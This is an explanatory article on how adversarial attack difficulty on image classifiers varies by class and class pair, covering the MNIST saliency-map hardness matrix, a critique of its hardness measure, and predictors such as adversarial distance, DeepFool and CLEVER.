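# Why some classes are easier than others to push across a classifier's decision boundary, and how that difficulty is measured

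## What does it mean for one class to be easier to attack than another?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since developed many ways to find such alterations and defend against them. They usually report the results as one figure for a whole model, although its classes are seldom equally easy to attack. In *GF-Score* (2026), a comparison of per-class robustness, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Anyone claiming that cats are easier to attack than cars has to specify how they measure the alteration and which wrong labels count, because different choices can rank the classes differently.

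### Classifiers, boundaries and the size of a change

A classifier takes an input (for an image, its pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks also pass the logits through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their order. The predicted class changes at the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal. An attacker adds a perturbation to the input to push it across that boundary.

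Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) compare in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 is the number of features changed, which in practice are pixels. L2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature, so a limit in this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no pixel changes by more than the limit.

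The three norms can give very different sizes for the same change. In a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L0 size of 784 and an L2 size of 2.8, but an L-infinity size of only 0.1. Carlini and Wagner think none of the three perfectly matches what people see. A class may be easy to attack in one norm and hard in another, so a figure for difficulty means little unless the norm is stated.

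### Which wrong answers count

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model outputs the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked attackers' goals by ambition, from merely lowering the model's confidence to making it classify a particular image as a particular wrong class. That last goal involves an ordered pair of classes, the source (the input's true class) and the target (the class the attacker wants the model to output). Sources and targets are not interchangeable, so an 8 classified as a 3 and a 3 classified as an 8 belong to different pairs, and the paper introduced a matrix with a separate hardness value for each pair.

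For a single input, the smallest change that causes any error is the smallest of the changes needed to reach each wrong class. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a minimum over the wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result, one that needs less computation but is often less accurate. They prefer to report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a target picked at random. An untargeted figure covers only the easiest target, so it measures the distance to the nearest wrong class but not to the others.

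The word "targeted" can mislead when it describes an attack that aims at a chosen class but counts any misclassification as a success. Some of the attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) work this way, so their success rates measure untargeted difficulty.

### Three classes on a line

Suppose that every input is a single number and that classes A, B and C have their centres at 0, 2 and 6. A model that assigns each input to the nearest centre has decision boundaries at 1 and at 4. (Setting each logit to minus the distance from that class's centre produces exactly this model.) The cost of an attack is then the distance that the input has to move. Starting from the centre of each class, and treating an input that reaches the boundary as having crossed it, the costs are these:

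| Source class | Target A | Target B | Target C | Any error | Average over targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (centre 0) | – | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B (centre 2) | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C (centre 6) | 5 | 2 | – | 2 | 3.5 |

An attack from one class to another can need a larger change than the reverse attack, even though the distance between the two classes' centres is the same in both directions. The change needed is the distance from the centre of the source class to the near edge of the target's region. The centres of A and C are 6 apart. C's region begins at 4, which is 4 away from A's centre, so going from A to C takes a change of 4. A's region ends at 1, which is 5 away from C's centre, so going from C to A takes a change of 5.

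Whether A is as easy to attack as B depends on the attacker's goal. If any error will do, both classes have a distance of 1. If the attacker needs a specific wrong class, which could be either of the other two, B is easier to attack. Its average distance is 1.5, compared with 2.5 for A, because an input from A has to cross all of B's region to reach C. Averaging the columns gives the distance that inputs from other classes must move to enter a given class, which is 3 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C. By these averages, B, the middle class, is the easiest both to leave and to enter.

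### Average distance and success at a fixed budget

The table uses one input per class, but a real class holds many inputs at different distances from the boundary. Researchers summarise them in two basic ways. They can average the minimal perturbation, which is the smallest change in a stated norm that makes the model err, or they can fix a perturbation budget, written epsilon, and record the success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the intended error within that budget. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, defines both quantities for a single class. The first is the average distance from inputs of that class to the nearest input that the model labels as something else. The second is the robust accuracy of the class, the probability that the model labels an input of the class correctly and that no change within epsilon alters this. Subtracting robust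 accuracy from 1 gives the share of inputs on which a perfect untargeted attack ends in an error.

Each summary has its own family of attacks, which *AttackBench* (2024) formulates as separate optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most confident error it can find while keeping the change within epsilon. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. This is harder, but it gives a distance for every input, so one can calculate the accuracy under attack at any budget by counting the inputs whose distance exceeds it, without running the attack again. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) presents this as an advantage of minimum-norm attacks. Plotted against epsilon, the share of inputs whose distance exceeds the budget falls from the ordinary accuracy towards zero. The area under this curve equals the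 average minimal perturbation, and the height of the curve at a given epsilon is the robust accuracy at that budget.

The curves of attack success against budget for two classes can cross. Suppose half the inputs of class P lie at distance 1 from the boundary and half at distance 9, while every input of class Q lies at distance 4. With a budget of 2, attacks succeed on half of P and none of Q. With a budget of 5, they succeed on half of P and all of Q. The average distance is 5 for P and 4 for Q. P is therefore easier to attack at a budget of 2, but Q is easier at a budget of 5 and by average distance.

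Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, constructed two classifiers whose robustness ranking reverses as the attack budget changes, then found the same reversal among trained classifiers. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, a model with adversarial training (a defence described below) misclassified 38% of test images under attack, while a model trained with a different robust method misclassified 43%. At 8/255, the figures were 92% and 73%. Rankings also depend on the budget for stronger models. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L2 budget away from the value that a standard benchmark uses, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places. These studies compare models, but a ranking of classes can change with the budget in the same way.

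Bastani and colleagues instead measure adversarial frequency and adversarial severity. Frequency is the share of inputs with an error within the budget. Severity is the average distance to the nearest error among those inputs, and a smaller distance is worse. At a budget of 5, class Q fails more often than class P, but P's failures are more severe, with an average distance of 1 compared with 4 for Q.

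All these quantities require the true minimal perturbation, which usually can't be found by exact search for large networks. An attack finds a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist, so distances from attacks are upper estimates, and robust accuracy from attacks may be too high. Scionis and colleagues reduce this error by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each input. When classes are compared, an attack that searches badly around one class would make that class look harder to attack than it is. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) ranked images by the size of the change that a one-step attack needed, and again by the size that a stronger, repeated-step attack needed. The rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.95 for three CIFAR-10 models, which offers some reassurance. However, that result concerns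 single images, and a small bias across a whole class could still exist despite the high correlation.

Measures also differ in how they treat inputs that the model already misclassifies. Dohmatob's definition gives them a distance of zero, as do Carlini and Wagner when they report the easiest target. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, instead measure the change that flips the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so they don't use the true labels. Suppose a model mislabels a fifth of class A, and flipping its answers on the rest takes an average change of 1.0. It labels all of class B correctly, and flipping those answers takes an average change of 0.9. Class A is easier to attack than class B if mistakes count as zero, because its average falls to 0.8, but harder if the average covers only correctly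 labeled inputs. A class may therefore look easier to attack partly because the model misclassifies more of it to begin with.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is also the usual measure of defences, especially adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs perturbed to make it err. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) frames adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find, for each training input, the change within the budget that most increases the model's loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. The outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average loss on these altered inputs. For the inner problem, the paper uses projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and, after each step,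 moves the input back within the budget if it has gone outside. The paper's best models were 89% accurate under attack on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10.

Overall robust accuracy is the mean of the classes' robust accuracies, weighted by how common each class is. With ten equally common classes, an overall figure of 46% could come from ten classes at 46%, or from five at 80% and five at 12%. The training objective also averages the loss over all inputs, so an improvement on a strong class counts as much as an equal improvement on a weak one.

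### Inputs, classes, models and data

Difficulty can belong to a single input, a class, a class pair, a trained model or the data distribution, and evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. In the example on the line, an input of class A at 0.8 needs a move of 0.2 to cause an error, while one at –1 needs a move of 2. A figure for class A averages over both. Raina and Gales study individual inputs. They measure the smallest perturbation that changes the label one model gives to one image, and they separate images that are vulnerable on every model they tried from images that are vulnerable on only one.

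Another training run might put the boundary between A and B at 0.5 instead of 1. The data would be the same and the model would still label all three centres correctly, but A would be misclassified after a move of 0.5 and B only after 1.5, so the two would no longer be tied. Averaged over targets, B would still be easier, at 1.75 against 2.25, so the two measures would now disagree about which class is easier. A ranking of classes from one trained model may therefore reflect where that model happened to put its boundaries.

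Some of the difficulty lies in the data. The centres of A and B are 2 apart, so any boundary between them passes within a distance of 1 of at least one centre. The centres of B and C are 4 apart, so a boundary can lie 2 from each. Fawzi and colleagues proved similar limits for problems with two classes. For linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features, their upper limit on the average minimal perturbation depends on the distance between the means of the two classes. It holds regardless of how the classifier is trained. If the means are close together, every linear classifier with few errors is easy to attack.

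Such a limit applies to a family of models and may not hold for a more flexible family. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every image correctly from total brightness alone, but in a version with four pixels and a brightness offset of 0.05 per pixel, a change of L2 length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier is equally accurate on the same data, but it uses products of pixel values to detect the line's direction, so an attacker has to alter the line visibly to fool it. Showing that a class is weak because of the data therefore requires evidence about every model in a stated family, and measurements on a single trained network are not enough.

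## How was the difficulty of turning one digit into another first measured?

The hardness matrix for pairs of classes comes from an experiment on handwritten digits, which Papernot and colleagues posted in November 2015 and published at an IEEE security conference the following year. They mainly wanted to present a targeted attack that changes few pixels. Because they ran it on every ordered pair of digits, they could also study which digits were easiest to turn into which others. To measure this, they proposed the hardness H(s,t) of a source class s and a target class t.

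### The network and the saliency map

The digits came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images. Papernot and colleagues classified them with a version of LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits. Its two rounds of filtering pick out local patterns and shrink the image, and then a layer of 500 units combines the results into ten outputs, one per digit. After training, the network labelled 99.41% of the test images correctly.

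The attack uses the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Each derivative gives the rate at which one output changes as one input increases. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two numbers. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95, and the derivative spikes in that region. The derivative is small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can tell that small changes there would barely affect the output.

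A digit image has 784 pixels and the network has ten outputs, which makes 7,840 derivatives. The attack condenses them into a saliency map, which scores every pixel for a chosen target class. A pixel scores above zero only if it meets two conditions:

- Brightening the pixel raises the output for the target class, so the derivative of that output is positive.
- Brightening the pixel lowers the outputs of all the other classes taken together, so the sum of their derivatives is negative.

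The score is the first derivative multiplied by the size of the second sum. The second condition applies only to the sum, so the output for one wrong class may rise as long as the others fall by more.

This calculation uses logits. Papernot and colleagues found that the final softmax step produces extreme derivatives, which make the map less accurate. The second condition would also be redundant with probabilities, because they always add up to 1. When the target's probability rises, the other classes' combined probability falls by the same amount. Logits can all rise together, so the second condition excludes pixels that would mostly raise the other classes' logits. Carlini and Wagner call the attack JSMA (Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack) and distinguish a version that uses logits (JSMA-Z) from one that uses probabilities (JSMA-F).

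Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pixels in pairs, adding their derivatives together. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a target derivative of 5, but its derivatives for the other classes sum to 0.1, which fails the second condition. Another has a sum of –6 for the other classes but a target derivative of –0.5, which fails the first. Together they have a target derivative of 4.5 and a sum of –5.9, so the pair meets both conditions, with a score of about 26.6.

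At each step the attack recomputes the derivatives, finds the pair of pixels with the highest score, sets both to full brightness and removes them from the search. It stops when the network predicts the target class, when it reaches a cap on the number of changed pixels, or when no pixels are left. Papernot and colleagues chose full brightness because smaller increases meant changing more pixels. The attack never undoes a change, even if a later one makes it unnecessary, so the number of pixels it changes is an upper estimate of the minimal perturbation in the L0 norm.

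### 270,000 attempts

In a first trial, the researchers took one image of each digit and set no cap on distortion, the percentage of pixels changed. The attack succeeded for all 90 class pairs, with distortion ranging from 0.26% (two pixels) to 13.78% (108 pixels). When they started from a blank image, the attack produced digits a person can recognise for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, which suggests that the map finds some of the features that make up a class.

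The main experiment used three sets of 10,000 images, one each from the training, validation and test data. The researchers tried to turn each image into each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts, with distortion capped at 14.5% of the pixels. The attack changes two pixels per step, so the cap allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels. It reached its target in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 pixels, and the average over all attempts was 4.44%. Success rates on the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so images the network had trained on were no harder to attack than new ones.

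Papernot and colleagues set the cap at 14.5% because higher caps hardly increased the success rate. The cap turned out to be close to the point where people begin to misread the images. The team showed altered digits to 184 people recruited online. Up to a distortion of 14.29% (112 pixels), participants identified the original digit about 90% of the time, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images in a separate test. Above that level, they identified it 71% of the time.

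### Which digits were hard

To compare class pairs, the researchers broke down the 90,000 attempts on test images by source and target. They presented the success rates as a shaded matrix, with a row for each source class and a column for each target class, and picked out these digits:

| Role of the digit | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Source class | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 7, 9 |
| Target class | 1, 7 | 0, 8, 9 |

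Four digits were easy for the attack as either the source or the target, but hard as the other. It was hard to turn a 0 or an 8 into another digit but easy to turn other digits into a 0 or an 8, and the reverse was true for 1 and 7. Only 9 was easy in both roles. A single vulnerability score per digit would hide the difference between the roles by averaging them.

The attack may be part of the reason. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a dark background, and this attack can only brighten pixels. It can add strokes to a 1 until the network classifies it as an 8, but it can't remove the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 1. The paper doesn't offer this explanation, and the explanation doesn't account for 2 or 9, but it could be tested with the version of the attack that darkens pixels.

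A second matrix gives the average distortion of the successful attempts for each pair. Pairs with low success rates generally needed more distortion, and the column for target 1 had both the lowest success rates and the highest distortions. This pattern would be expected with a cap on distortion, because if a pair typically needs a distortion close to the cap, many of its images will need more than the cap allows, and those attempts fail. The average then leaves out the most difficult images, so it understates the difficulty of the pairs with the most failed attempts. For example, if half the images of a pair need a distortion of 10% and the other half need 20%, a cap of 14.5% gives an average of 10% for the successful attempts, although the true average is 15%.

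To find out why some pairs needed more distortion, Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. An attack must first make the network stop predicting the source class. If the network then predicts a third class, the attack needs further changes to reach the target. Pairs with high distortion needed more changes to leave the source class, but the further distortion needed to reach the target was similar across pairs. The researchers link this to the network's greater confidence in some source classes.

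Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, recorded the logits at each step of one such attack, which turned a 1 into an 8 in ten steps. The network predicted 1 through the eighth step, 4 at the ninth and 8 at the tenth. The logit for 1 fell from 788 at the start to –119 at the ninth step. In this one case, the attack took nine of its ten steps to leave the source class.

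Confidence in the source class can explain why some rows of the matrix are harder than others, but not why the column for 1 is so hard, because an image of a 3 starts with the same confidence whichever wrong digit the attacker wants. How hard it is to move an image out of its source class may also depend on the target, because the map selects different pixels for each one. If the pixels that raise the logit for 1 do little to lower the logit for 3, the attack will need to change many of them before the network stops predicting 3.

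### The hardness measure

Success rate and average distortion each depend on the cap, and each leaves out information that the other contains. Papernot and colleagues combined them by running the attack at several caps. Each cap gives a success rate, written τ, and an average distortion, written D here (the paper uses ε, which elsewhere stands for the perturbation budget). Hardness is the area under the curve of average distortion plotted against success rate:

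H(s,t) = ∫ D(s,t,τ) dτ

With a finite number of caps, K, they approximated the area by the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

H(s,t) ≈ the sum, for k from 1 to K – 1, of (τₖ₊₁ – τₖ) × (Dₖ₊₁ + Dₖ) / 2

Each term is the gain in success rate from one cap to the next, multiplied by the average distortion between the two points. A pair gets a high value if gains in success come only at high distortion.

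The researchers used nine caps. Seven of them lay between 0.3% and 12.8%, and the other two were 25.5% and 38.3%. The lowest allows two changed pixels and the highest 300. They made 9,000 attempts at each cap, or about 100 per class pair, so small differences between pairs could be due to chance. The hardness matrix looked much like the matrix of average distortions, but Papernot and colleagues consider it more accurate because it draws on several caps. The two highest caps are well above the level at which people began to misread the digits, so for the hardest pairs, part of H may come from images in which a person can no longer clearly see the source digit.

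H can be calculated only after running the attacks. The paper also proposes a score, adversarial distance, meant to predict difficulty beforehand.

For example, suppose that for an invented pair, P, average distortion (in percent of pixels) rises in a straight line from 0 to 4 as the success rate rises from 0 to 100%. A single trapezoid covers the whole area under the line, so H is 1 × (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

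The average distortion for P at full success is 4, twice its hardness, because D is itself an average over all the successes so far. The attack follows the same path whatever the cap, so a higher cap keeps the earlier successes and adds others with higher distortion. At a success rate of 10%, D is the average for the easiest tenth of the images. At 20%, it is the average for the easiest fifth, which includes that same tenth. The integral therefore counts the easiest images many times and the hardest only near its end.

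For a pair that reaches 100% success, each image's weight in H is –ln u, where u is the image's rank by distortion as a share of all images, counting from the easiest. The weight is about 2.3 for an image a tenth of the way up the ranking, 0.7 for the middle image and 0.1 for one nine tenths of the way up, whereas an ordinary average would give every image a weight of 1. H therefore mostly reflects the easier images of a pair, and two pairs with the same average distortion can differ in hardness if one has a wider spread of distortions.

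### Pairs that never reach full success

The formula has a more serious problem, which Papernot and colleagues don't discuss. The integral stops at the highest success rate the pair reaches, so images on which the attack always fails add nothing to H. In a second invented pair, Q, the attack never succeeds on more than half the images, and average distortion rises linearly from 0 to 6 as the success rate goes from 0 to 50%. The hardness of Q is 0.5 × (0 + 6) / 2 = 1.5.

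| Measure | Pair P | Pair Q |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate | 100% | 50% |
| Average distortion at 50% success | 2 | 6 |
| H over the pair's own range | 2 | 1.5 |
| H from 0 to 50% success | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Q is harder than P by ordinary standards. The attack never succeeds on half of Q's images, and reaching a 50% success rate takes three times as much distortion as it does for P. Yet H is lower for Q, which would make it the easier pair. If every attempt on a pair fails, H is 0, the lowest possible value.

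The flaw matters when pairs reach different top success rates, because their integrals then cover different ranges. In the 2015 experiment the overall success rate was already 97% at a cap of 14.5%, and H included caps of up to 38.3%, so the effect was probably small for most pairs. But the rate for a single target digit could still have been much lower. About 2,650 of the 90,000 attempts on test images failed at the 14.5% cap. If all of those had been attempts to produce a 1, the success rate for that target would have been about 70%.

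Wei and colleagues found much larger differences when they ran a saliency-map attack on MNIST that could change at most 15% of pixels. Success rates for single pairs ranged from 0% to 97%. The attack turned 94.4% of 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of 7s into 9s. It turned 97% of 1s into 8s but only 0.1% of 1s into 0s, although Papernot and colleagues had found 0 an easy target.

The success rate averaged about 26% over all pairs, far below the 97% of the earlier experiment, which used almost the same cap. The two teams used different networks. Wei and colleagues regard probabilities and logits as equivalent for this attack, whereas Papernot and colleagues got better results with logits. Either difference could have contributed to the lower success rate.

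These figures show that H puts two real pairs in the wrong order. For 1 into 0, H could be at most 0.015, because the success rate never exceeds 0.1% and the distortion can't exceed 15%. For 1 into 8, H would be at least 0.12, because 97% of the attempts succeeded and each changed at least one pixel, or 0.13% of the image. By this measure, the almost impossible change would be at least eight times easier than the one that nearly always worked.

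One remedy is to calculate H only over success rates that every pair reaches. Up to 50% success, H is 0.5 for P and 1.5 for Q, which puts them in the right order. But the comparison ignores the harder half of P's images, and the pair with the lowest maximum success rate determines the range for all the others. The results of Wei and colleagues would have no common range, because the attack never succeeded on some pairs.

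Dividing H by the top success rate also puts P and Q in the right order, at 2 and 3, but the figure for Q still describes only the images on which the attack worked. Researchers can instead count the failures at a minimum distortion. Average distortion can't fall as the success rate rises, so extending Q's curve at a constant 6 up to 100% gives the lowest value H could have if the attack eventually succeeded on the remaining images, which is 1.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. Whichever method researchers use, they need to report the top success rate next to H, since H alone doesn't show how much of the class it covers.

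The top success rate also depends on how well the attack searches. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) repeated the digit experiment with the same 14.5% cap in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on a LeNet about as accurate as the original, which confirms the earlier result. It succeeded in only 87.3% of attempts on test images when the LeNet had been trained to 99.98% accuracy on the training images.

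They then improved the saliency map by weighting each class by its current probability. The original map gives all the other classes equal weight, even those whose probability is already close to zero and can hardly fall further. They also lowered the scores of pixels with little room left to brighten, because the original map doesn't account for a pixel's current brightness. With both changes, the success rate on the more accurate network rose to 98.7%, and the average number of changed pixels in successful attempts fell from 44.6 to 35.5. So for at least 89% of the images on which the original attack failed on that network, a better choice of pixels could reach the target within the same cap.

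## Can vulnerability be predicted before an attack is run?

Measuring the hardness of a class pair takes hundreds of attacks, and a better attack would change the result. Hardness is also an average, and images of the same digit can lie at very different distances from the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that a defender could calculate for a single input without attacking it. The defender could then find vulnerable inputs in advance and average their scores to find vulnerable class pairs. The researchers tried several complicated estimators, some based on second derivatives, before settling on a simple count taken from the saliency map.

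### Counting the useful pixels

Their score, the adversarial distance A(X,t) of an input X from a target class t, uses the saliency map from the first step of the attack. It is one minus the share of features with a positive saliency value:

A(X,t) = 1 – (number of features with positive saliency for t) / M

Here M is the total number of features, which is 784 for a digit image. If 196 pixels have positive saliency, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means brightening would help the attacker at very few pixels, so the attack should be hard. In their experiment, Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels, to match the attack.

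They also proposed a robustness score for a whole network F, the lowest adversarial distance over all inputs and targets:

R(F) = min A(X,t)

Papernot and colleagues suggest that the training set is large enough to give a good approximation. But a single image and target determine the minimum. Adding images can lower it but never raise it, so a network tested on more images will tend to look weaker. They mention the average as an alternative and leave the choice to future work.

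As evidence for A(X,t), the researchers averaged it for each class pair using 1,000 samples and compared the resulting matrix with the hardness matrix by eye. The two look alike, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. A match between averages can't show that the score identifies the vulnerable images within a class, which was one of its purposes. And since the attack uses the same saliency map to choose pixels, the score might match the hardness measured with this attack but not with others.

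### A test on a linear classifier

A linear classifier is a useful test because exact distances to its decision boundary are easy to calculate. The example below is a new derivation, not one from the paper. Each image has four pixels, x₁ to x₄, and v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ – x₄. The logit of the source class is 1 – v/2 and the logit of the target class is v/2, so the boundary is at v = 1.

Brightening any of the first three pixels raises the target's logit and lowers the source's. Brightening the fourth does the opposite. Three of the four pixels therefore have positive saliency, and A(X,t) is 0.25. A linear classifier has the same derivatives everywhere, so the score is 0.25 for every image, however far it lies from the boundary:

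| Case | Pixel values | Logit gap | Smallest L2 change | A(X,t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near image | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Far image | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Near image, weights a tenth as large | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The far image needs a change 16 times as large as the near image does, but both have the same score. In the L0 norm, the near image needs one changed pixel and the far image needs two. The last row shows a second classifier with weights a tenth as large and constants adjusted to keep the same logit gap at the near image. The near image then needs a change ten times as large, but its score is the same. R(F) is 0.25 for both classifiers.

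The score A(X,t) also cannot distinguish between source classes in a linear classifier, because the saliency map there depends only on the target. For a linear digit classifier, it would rate all source digits equally for a given target, so it could not reproduce the finding that 0 and 8 are hard to turn into other digits.

Deep networks are not linear, so their scores vary from image to image. But many consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, and A(X,t) is constant there. An image could therefore move some distance towards the boundary without its score changing. The count also includes pixels that are already at full brightness.

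### The logit gap and the slope

A(X,t) leaves out two quantities: how far the target's logit is behind, and how fast the attacker can close that gap. For a linear classifier, these are enough to calculate the distance exactly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use the following formula for the L2 distance from an input to the boundary between classes s and t:

distance = (logit of s – logit of t) / ‖wₛ – wₜ‖

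The vectors wₛ and wₜ hold the weights of the two classes, and the double bars stand for Euclidean length. A change of length 1 reduces the gap most when it points straight at the boundary, and the reduction then equals the length of wₛ − wₜ. In the example that length is 2, so the near image is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 from the boundary and the far one is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 from it. For the L-infinity norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, which is 4 here, so changing every pixel of the near image by 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 is enough to reach the boundary.

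With more than two classes, the formula gives the distance at which the target overtakes the source, but a third class may still have a higher logit than both. For example, the logits for the three classes on a line, with centres at 0, 2 and 6, can be written as 0 for A, 4x – 4 for B and 12x – 36 for C. At A's centre, the gap between A and C is 36 and the slopes differ by 12, so the formula gives a distance of 3. At x = 3, however, the model predicts B, and it doesn't predict C until x = 4. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on the distance to a particular target, while its smallest value over all targets is the exact distance to the nearest error.

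In a nonlinear model, the slope changes between the input and the boundary. Suppose the gap at an input is 2, and it falls at a rate of 1 per unit of distance for the first 0.5 units toward the boundary and at a rate of 5 after that. The gap is 1.5 after the first 0.5 units and reaches zero after another 0.3, so the boundary is 0.8 away. Dividing the gap by the slope at the input gives 2, which is 2.5 times the true distance.

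DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the predicted class changes. On a LeNet for MNIST, its changes averaged 20% of the length of the image vector, compared with 25% for an older optimisation method and 100% for a one-step attack. But DeepFool is itself an attack, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

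A defender who wants a safe lower bound on the distance can instead divide the logit gap by its steepest slope anywhere nearby. In the example, this gives 2 / 5 = 0.4, below the true distance of 0.8. The steepest slope within a region is the gap's local Lipschitz constant. If the constant covers all inputs within some radius, no change smaller than both that radius and the gap divided by the constant can raise the target class's logit above the source class's.

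### Estimating the steepest slope

Finding the steepest slope around an image means searching a space with 784 dimensions for MNIST and 150,528 for the ImageNet photographs that researchers commonly use. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate it by sampling. They called their score CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For one image and one target, the calculation works as follows:

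1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a fixed radius of the image, and calculate the slope of the logit gap at each point.
2. Keep the steepest slope from each batch, which leaves 500 values.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these values. This is a distribution for maxima that has a finite upper end, and the fitted upper end is the estimate of the steepest slope.
4. Divide the logit gap at the image by this estimate. If the result exceeds the sampling radius, use the radius instead.

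CLEVER's fit lets its estimate go beyond the steepest slope in the sample. An untargeted score is the lowest of the scores for all the wrong classes. The full procedure takes 512,000 slope calculations per image and target, but running only 50 or 100 batches of them usually gave similar scores. On one graphics card, 50 batches took about seven minutes for Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier. CLEVER is much slower than the saliency attack on digits, which took less than a second per image, but its score doesn't depend on any particular attack.

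Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the L2 changes found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for three kinds of target: the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest probability), a random class and the least likely class. These are the averages for two of their networks:

| Network | Measure | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Attack | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 |
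| ResNet-50, ImageNet | CLEVER | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.357 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Attack | 0.262 | 0.673 | 1.123 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | CLEVER | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.620 |

For ResNet-50, the average CLEVER scores rank the three kinds of target in the same order as the attack did. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the scores hardly differ between the three, even though the attack needed a change more than four times as large for the least likely class as for the runner-up. These averages also don't show how well CLEVER would rank particular class pairs, because they group the targets by their probability for each image.

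CLEVER is meant to estimate a lower limit on the minimal perturbation, but on the small network its average for the runner-up is more than twice the average change that the attack needed. The change an attack finds is at least as large as the minimal one, so any score above it is too high. On Inception-v3, this was true of 15% to 25% of images in the L2 norm, depending on the target, compared with at most 4% for the other two ImageNet networks. Some of the remaining scores may also be too high, since a better attack could have found smaller changes.

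Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it. He imagined rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a vulnerable network. The rounding hardly affects the network's predictions, but it makes the logit gap change in steps, so that it is flat almost everywhere. The random points CLEVER samples would nearly always fall on the flat parts, so it would measure a slope of zero and rate the network as highly robust.

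A staircase has no finite steepest slope, so CLEVER's theory doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps. These satisfy the theory, but the samples can still miss them. Computer rounding errors can flatten slopes in a similar way, and a user who gets a good score has no warning of this.

The developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that they intended the score for people who know how the network works and can skip the rounding step when calculating slopes. They did this for an ImageNet network with inputs processed by coarser colour levels or JPEG compression. For random targets, the average score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with coarser colour levels and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the processing no longer made the network look more robust. They also argued that using logits and sampling many points makes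 unnoticed flat regions less of a problem.

The reply deals with flat regions that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that a user could remove those. The estimate still isn't a guarantee, because a good fit to the sampled slopes can't rule out a small, steep region that none of the samples reached. Deliberate masking also isn't the only cause of overestimates, since the scores were too high for Inception-v3, an ordinary network with no such defence.

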